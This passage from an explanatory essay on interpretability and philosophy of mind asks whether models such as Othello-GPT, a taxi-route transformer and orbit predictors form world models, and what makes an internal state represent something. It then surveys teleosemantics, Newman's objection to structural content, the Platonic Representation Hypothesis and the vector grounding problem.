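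The results for Othello are less negative than they first appear. The researchers gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained a transformer on 100 labelled examples, and repeated this 100 times with new labels. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained to predict moves scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. One without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, training on Othello moves did not make the network rely more on the state of the board.

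The same study also included more natural tasks than predicting random labels. The transformer trained on Othello reached 95.6% accuracy at judging which colour had more discs on the board, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one. It also did better at comparing discs in the two halves of the board and along its edges. So Othello training did give the network something useful for new tasks, even if it was not a complete representation of the board.

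Vafa and colleagues suggest that the transformer carries over the set of legal moves. It had more trouble telling two boards apart if they allowed the same moves (0.46) than if they didn't (0.63). Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the taxi model, which also had an accurate map. Grouping by legal moves therefore doesn't prove that a network lacks a more detailed model.

### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's forces

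Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbit model's failure to how its position data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token. The embeddings of these tokens start out random, so neighbouring positions are initially no more alike than distant ones, and the network has to learn the order of the bins from data. It learned this only roughly. The best linear probe for position had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit looked like four fuzzy clouds. A network that can't measure distance accurately is unlikely to find a law that depends on it.

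Liu and colleagues fed the coordinates in as ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. The network then learned a good model of orbits, but not Newton's. When it was given 100 earlier positions, linear probes recovered the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it was given only two, the probes recovered the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9).

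Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force law both describe an orbit correctly, and Kepler described the ellipses decades before Newton explained them. The network that used more past positions also predicted better, because many noisy points determine an ellipse more reliably than two points determine a force. Training a network to predict orbits therefore doesn't favor Newton's description over Kepler's.

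The Newtonian result is partly built into the task. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where a is the acceleration, or force per unit of mass. A network that sees only r(t) and r(t − Δt) has to supply the last term somehow, and a linear combination of its inputs and output nearly gives the components of the force. The "learned" and "emergent" conditions exist to catch cases like this. The strength of the force is not such a combination, though, and the probes recovered that too. Since all this evidence comes from probes, it also leaves open whether the network could apply the force to a new task, which was the original question.

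### Two networks that draw the same picture

Even perfect performance on a task does not show how a network is organised internally. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) makes this point with small networks that each draw one image by taking the coordinates of a pixel and returning its colour. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images over many generations by picking the ones they liked. The others learned the same images, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple, through gradient descent, the usual training method.

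Suppose a network has to draw a butterfly. It can compute one wing as a function of height and distance from the centre line, then use the result on both sides. Or it can compute the left and right wings separately and happen to get matching results. The images are identical, but changing the wing's shape alters both sides in the first network and only one in the second. An orderly arrangement like the first is called a "unified factored representation". In a "fractured entangled representation", one regularity is split among unconnected parts, and parts that should be independent interfere with each other. The fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that conventional training tends to produce this second kind.

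The researchers changed individual weights and observed the effect on the image. Images from the Picbreeder networks changed in organised ways, while those from networks trained by gradient descent did not. But individual coordinates often mean little, so a network could look disorderly only because the researchers examined it along the wrong axes. To check this, they examined the main directions of variation in the skull network and changed the butterfly networks' weights along random directions. The first check made the network trained by gradient descent look slightly more orderly, but neither check removed the difference.

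*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that orderly networks forget less when they are repeatedly trained on one version of an image and then another. The control is a version of the skull with an X that doesn't fit the orderly network's structure. If order helps only with changes that fit the structure, both kinds of network should forget here.

These networks are very different from a language model, since each draws only a single image. The Picbreeder networks also produced many other images before their final one, so they differ from the networks they are compared with in history as well as training method. According to the follow-up, there is no general way to produce orderly networks, which makes the hypothesis hard to test on anything larger. The examples do show that networks with identical outputs can have very different internal structure,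 and that further training can reveal the difference.

### A ladder of evidence

These tests are progressively harder to pass. A state is decodable if a simple probe can read it, and the network uses the state if changing it alters the output as predicted. The state is consistent if the network treats the same situation the same way, regardless of how the situation arose or what the task is. The strongest evidence is that the network also applies the state to situations or tasks it was not trained on.

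| Evidence | Othello, random games | Taxi, random walks | Orbits, coordinates as tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decodable | Yes | Yes | Position only roughly |
| Used | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| Consistent | Mostly | Partly; fails on long, unusual routes | No; different answers for very similar states |
| Carried over | Partly; helps with new questions about the board | Partly; copes with many detours | No; a different force law for each sample |

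A model can fail a higher-level test and still pass lower-level ones, as the taxi model did. Passing at one level doesn't guarantee passing at the next, and many claims about language models rest on the lowest level alone. The maps of cities can be decoded, for example, but there is little evidence that the models use them. The evidence for countries in Claude's J-space goes further, because several kinds of question draw on the same representation. Number words failed that test, so each concept needs its own evidence.

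## What makes an internal state about something in the world

The taxi model trained on random walks has an internal state for almost every Manhattan intersection and uses it to choose the next move. But the model received only tokens, so the state could be about an intersection or about the set of token sequences that lead there. Since the two always occur together in the training data, a probe that detects one also detects the other. The same difficulty arises for brains, and philosophers have worked on it for decades. They use the word "content" for what a state is about, and they ask what determines the content of a state that correlates with many things.

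### The horse in poor light

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, measures how much information a state R carries about a feature z by their mutual information,

I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R),

where H(z) is the average uncertainty about z in bits and H(z | R) is the uncertainty that remains once we know R.

Information of this kind is everywhere. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out that tree rings carry information about a tree's age with no mind or machine involved. This information is also symmetric. A city carries as much information about its map as the map does about the city, but only the map is a representation. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) adds that information is always true, whereas a representation can be false.

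If an internal state is about whatever it correlates with best, it is hard to explain how the state can ever be wrong. In an invented set of 1,000 photographs, 90 show dogs and 10 show horses in poor light. A detector responds to these 100 and no others. By the formula, its state carries 0.39 bits about whether the photograph shows a dog, but 0.47 bits about whether it shows a dog or a horse in poor light. The state therefore means "dog or horse in poor light", and the detector is right about the ten horses, which we would want to count as errors. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, a disjunction being a statement with an "or" in it.

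Landau and Keren (2026) describe a related puzzle in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. The dog, the light reflected from it and the image on the retina all help cause the state, so a theory based on causes has to explain why the state is about the dog rather than the light or the image.

Experiments can rule out some candidates for what an internal state is about. Poldrack describes a brain area that responds strongly to human faces. Some researchers concluded that it is specialised for faces, but others found that it also responds to cars in car experts and to birds in bird-watchers. Almost everyone is an expert on faces, so faces and expertise usually go together. Neuroscientists separate such features by fitting a statistical model that estimates what each one adds, but this works only for features they thought to include. Even a complete list of what sets off the detector would not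 settle the disjunction problem, because it would not show which responses are mistakes.

### Functions and where they come from

A popular answer is that a state represents whatever its history has given it the function of indicating. Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske developed the classic versions of this view, which is called teleosemantics. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) uses neurons in the visual cortex as an example. Evolution kept these neurons because their firing correlated with edges in the scene, so their function is to indicate edges, and firing when there is no edge is an error.

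An internal state can even be wrong more often than it is right. Prey animals may flee more often from imaginary predators than from real ones, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed predator. Their alarm state still has the function of detecting predators. Likewise, if the dog detector persisted because responding to dogs was useful, its responses to horses are errors, however common they are.

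Learning can also supply a function, but *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* identifies a difficulty with the learning period in Dretske's account. In a standard version of the objection, only dogs set off a learner's state while it is acquiring its content. But a horse in poor light would also have set it off during that period if one had appeared, so the state already correlated with the presence of either a dog or a horse in poor light.

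Suppose a neural network is trained on photographs in which every dog stands on grass, and training strengthens an internal state that responds to the combination. The state's success in training is then equally consistent with it representing dogs, grass, or dogs on grass. So training can determine what a state represents only as precisely as its examples and rewards distinguish one feature from another.

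Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment, from 1987, raises a different objection to the view that content requires a history of selection. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, produces an exact duplicate of a human being. The duplicate behaves just like the original, but on this view none of its thoughts are about anything. Similarly, a random number generator could happen to output the exact parameters of a trained language model. The two models would give identical answers, but on this view only the trained one would have states with content.

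In his 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Nicholas Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled content at first, but holds that Swampman acquires it as he interacts with his surroundings, learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure. Landau and Keren consider this important for language models, which have a training history but no evolutionary history.

On Shea's account, we first identify something the system does robustly because selection or learning stabilised it. A state has content if its correlation with a feature of the world, or a structural correspondence with the world, helps explain how the system does this. The content therefore depends partly on how the rest of the system uses the state. When a horse activates a dog detector, the result is a false prediction if later processing uses the detector to predict barking, but there is no error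 if later processing uses it only to keep away from large animals.

*Use and usability* (2026) describes another way to explain how a state can misrepresent, based on the format a system can use. If later stages can read a state only linearly, even the best linear reader may make mistakes, and we can count these as misrepresentations although the state contains the full information. The paper also warns that information in a convenient format may not represent anything if no other part of the system receives it. For example, a probe could succeed on a state that later layers don't use.

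### Criteria for language models

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) applies these ideas to language models by proposing three criteria for representation. A pattern of states must carry information about a property, the model must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for a state to misrepresent the property.

Harding gives the example of the language model BERT classifying sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. Suppose it rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" and a researcher suggests that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. For Harding, this means that an internal state leads later layers to process the word as a verb although it is a noun. The researcher can test this explanation by changing the state to indicate a noun, which should make the model accept the sentence. If the model still rejects it, something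 else probably caused the rejection.

Yetman keeps the first two ideas but drops misrepresentation. A state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, using it makes robust behaviour related to the feature possible, and the state helps cause that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if small changes in conditions don't disrupt it. Unlike Harding, Yetman doesn't tie representation to a single task, because a map of Toronto should help explain any journey through the city.

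Yetman drops misrepresentation because the accuracy of a representation doesn't always determine whether its user succeeds. A driver whose map is right about Toronto's highways and wrong about everything else will do well on the highways. Another driver can get lost with an accurate map by consistently misreading it. These examples show that misrepresentation alone doesn't explain failure. But the first example depends on the map being wrong about the other streets, so it assumes that a representation can be false.

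The four conditions don't solve the disjunction problem either, though they exclude some irrelevant contents. A map carries information about the ink available at the factory, but doesn't represent it, because the driver's behaviour has nothing to do with ink. The dog detector is a harder case, because the same behaviour is related both to dogs and to the wider category of dogs or horses in poor light. Yetman explicitly leaves open whether language models represent the world or only text, and asks instead whether they have representations at all or merely look up memorised answers.

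### Newman's objection to structure

In other theories, content comes from how states are arranged. A street map represents a city partly because the points on the map are arranged in the same way as the places in the city. Philosophers call this structural representation, and the circle of months inside a language model looks like a good example. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) traces the underlying idea to Bertrand Russell, who argued that science reveals only the structure of reality.

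In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman argued that we learn almost nothing about the world from knowing only its structure, because any collection with enough items has some relation with the required structure. Suppose a network has four states, a, b, c and d, arranged in a ring so that each has two neighbours. They match the compass points north, east, south and west, but they also match the four seasons. They even match a teapot, a shoe, the Moon and the number 7, if we define "neighbour" by listing the pairs we need. If any relation is allowed, the claim that the world shares the ring's structure means only that the world contains at least four things.

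We can exclude the teapot by allowing only relations that don't depend on our choice, such as closeness in direction or in time. This doesn't exclude the seasons, and we still can't tell which state stands for north. Of the 24 ways to pair the four states with the four compass points, eight keep neighbours together. Suppose the network steers a robot, which turns clockwise when the state changes from a to b, from b to c, and so on. Only four pairings now fit. If state a also makes the robot drive north, only one does. The mapping that matters is the one the system uses, and to find it, researchers have to look at what the states do as well as how they are arranged.

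Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly hold that a matching structure can contribute to content, but only together with causes and history. They allow a possible exception for words such as "and" and "or", whose meaning may consist entirely of their relations to other expressions.

A 2022 colour experiment by Patel and Pavlick, which Yetman uses as evidence against look-up tables, also illustrates Newman's point. They gave a GPT model 60 examples that paired numerical colour codes with names, then tested it on codes from another part of the colour spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the pairs were scrambled. They then rotated the colour space, which changed the codes' names but preserved the relations between colours. The model did just as well, at 36%. It seems to have represented how colours are arranged, while the examples in the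 prompt determined which code stood for which colour.

Despite Newman's objection, a structural match can be nontrivial if researchers fix the relations in advance and the structure is irregular, because few mappings will then fit. The methods that translated between text-embedding models without matched examples depended on this, and would have failed if many mappings had fitted equally well. But they matched one model to another, so their success doesn't show what either model represents.

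### Does agreement between models show what they represent?

On the modest reading of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis that Landau and Keren describe, different models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produces their data. On a stronger reading, they are recovering the structure of reality itself. Landau and Keren object only to the stronger reading, which Huh and colleagues invite by comparing their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that successful scientific theories progressively reveal the structure of the world.

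They argue that similarity scores show how models arrange items, but not what a state is about or when it is wrong. For example, if two networks had dog detectors that also responded to horses in poor light, the detectors would agree perfectly, and their shared mistake would raise the score as much as a shared success.

This is a good argument against inferring content from agreement, but it is less decisive against realism, because agreement can be evidence of a common cause before anyone knows what the states mean. If the readings of two thermometers with different mechanisms rise and fall together, something outside them is probably responsible. Agreement between image and language models also suggests a common cause, which could be the objects themselves or the people who decide what to photograph and how to describe it. To tell these apart, researchers would need items that people usually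 describe in ways that don't match the facts.

One problem for convergent realism is that scientists have abandoned many theories that were once successful. The philosopher John Worrall responded that the mathematical structure of a theory survives even when scientists stop believing in the things it describes. A realist about neural networks could similarly claim that models converge only on structure. But Newman's objection would then apply, and the realist would have to specify which relations in the world the models have captured.

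Landau and Keren are less convincing when they use the work of Gröger and colleagues to suggest that the disjunction problem has practical consequences. Null calibration removes only chance agreement, but the disjunction problem remains even with a perfect correlation and unlimited data.

Whether or not this point is right, they recommend that future work study what states do in particular tasks and which later components use them. Interventions such as those on Othello-GPT come closer to this than any similarity score does.

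### One reality or overlapping Umwelten

Koepke and colleagues prefer the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's picture to Plato's. Uexküll used the word Umwelt for the world as a particular organism perceives it. A tick's world consists of temperature differences and a bat's of echoes, and the two may overlap only slightly. Koepke and colleagues think image models and language models likewise overlap in broad categories but not in the details.

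This fits the evidence on details better than a single shared representation does. Huh and colleagues could attribute the disagreement to information missing from short captions, but longer captions removed only part of the disagreement.

Overlapping Umwelten are compatible with one reality, since a tick and a bat can live in the same forest. The idea of overlapping Umwelten conflicts only with the claim that all good representations of the forest must be alike. Even there, the difference is smaller than the names suggest, because Huh and colleagues also expect representations to agree only as far as the two kinds of input share information.

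The comparison with animals is also imperfect. Koepke and colleagues cite the psychologist James Gibson, who argued that perception depends on what an organism can do in its environment. Most of the models in these comparisons don't act on anything. If Gibson's idea applies to models, two models that learn from the same images should arrange those images differently when they have to use them for different actions. Comparing image and text models can't test this, because they differ in both input and training task.

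### Can a model trained only on text refer to the world?

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything to the computer itself. He compared this to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which every unknown word leads only to more unknown words. Coelho Mollo and Millière call the corresponding question for neural networks the vector grounding problem. The problem is whether a model's vectors can be about dogs or rainstorms, or whether only human readers give them that meaning.

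Researchers use "grounding" for several different things, and Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five:

- Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it is about.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to perception and movement.
- Relational grounding connects it to other representations, such as "bachelor" to "unmarried".
- Communicative grounding is the work speakers do to reach a shared understanding.
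- Epistemic grounding connects words to a store of facts.

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds connect representations to more representations. To show that even rich sensory data isn't enough, they imagine an implant that records everything millions of people see, hear and do. A network trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings would learn many links between words, sights and movements. But like a language model, it would have learned only from data that other beings produced.

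The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions for referential grounding. A state must carry information about something in the world through suitable causal links to it, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information.

The first condition is easier to meet. Text about uranium exists because some people have handled uranium, and most of us can think about it only because we heard or read what others said. Coelho Mollo and Millière treat a language model as another link in this chain. But a model trained only on text is connected to everything this way, while people also have direct contact with many things.

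The second condition is harder to meet, because training on text rewards a model for predicting the next token, whether or not the text is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on fine-tuning, in which people rate a model's answers for qualities such as truthfulness. They argue that if training preserves certain states because those states help the model give true answers, then the model's success depends on the world and the states can misrepresent it.

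However, raters reward answers they believe to be true. When they share a mistaken belief, training favours the mistake, so the training history fits "what raters accept" better than "what is true". The disjunction problem therefore also arises for the reward. It is less serious when the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, for example when a program has to pass a test.

In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough, especially in formal domains such as board games. Tracking the board helps a model predict legal moves, so training can select internal states that track it. This is plausible for Othello, where the moves determine the board. The taxi model is less clear, because training compared its predictions only with the routes it learned from. If the city closed a street, the model's map would be wrong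 about Manhattan but still right about those routes.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also conclude that a model can refer to the world without images or a body, and that having them does not guarantee that it will. A model that receives pixels may represent only patterns of pixels unless its training selects states because they track something beyond those patterns. They think the case for reference is stronger in recent robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, because training favours states that help the robot act successfully.

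Critics disagree about how much this achieves. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, accepts that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues the problem remains unsolved. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) also distinguishes a model's connection to things in the world from the relations among its internal representations. In a comment on the blog post, Wojciech Kryszak points out that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers until their internal states guide successful behaviour, and asks what makes a language model different. A teleosemanticist can reply that the controller's states may have content too, which is less absurd than it sounds because Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think content implies a mind, understanding or consciousness.

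A model's states may have content that doesn't match any human concept. A state that researchers label "dog" might track some other combination of features that happened to be useful in training. If so, researchers could misidentify what the state represents even when a probe predicts the human label very well.

### What would count as evidence

The positions differ in what a researcher would need to show.

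| Position | Evidence it would require |
|---|---|
| Teleosemantics | Training or evolution preserved the state because it tracked this feature and not a correlated one |
| Shea | The state's relation to the feature explains how the system achieves an outcome that selection or learning stabilised |
| Harding | The model uses the information, and a wrong state makes later layers treat the input as if it had a different property |
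| Yetman | The information supports robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state helps cause that behaviour |
| Structural representation | The states match the structure of a domain under the mapping that the system itself uses |
| Strong convergent realism | Models agree on details across inputs and tasks, shared habits of description can't explain this, and there is independent evidence of what their states are about |
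| Overlapping Umwelten | Agreement stops at broad categories even when the inputs contain the same details |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | The state has a causal link to the feature, and its selection depended on carrying information about it |

On a teleosemantic theory, whether a state misrepresents a picture can depend on how the model was trained. Suppose a photograph shows a spider with only seven legs, and a vision-language model's state encodes "eight". If training rewarded the model only for predicting captions, and captions of spiders usually mention eight legs, the state did what training selected it to do, so it is hard to call the state an error about the legs in the picture. If further training rewarded correct counts and the state survived, the same state would misrepresent the picture.

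Yetman gives more weight to whether the state supports a range of behaviour related to number, such as comparing the spider with an insect or working out how many legs two spiders have. Researchers can test this on the finished network. To apply the teleosemantic criterion, they also need to know what the training rewarded, and much of this is not public for commercial models such as Claude.
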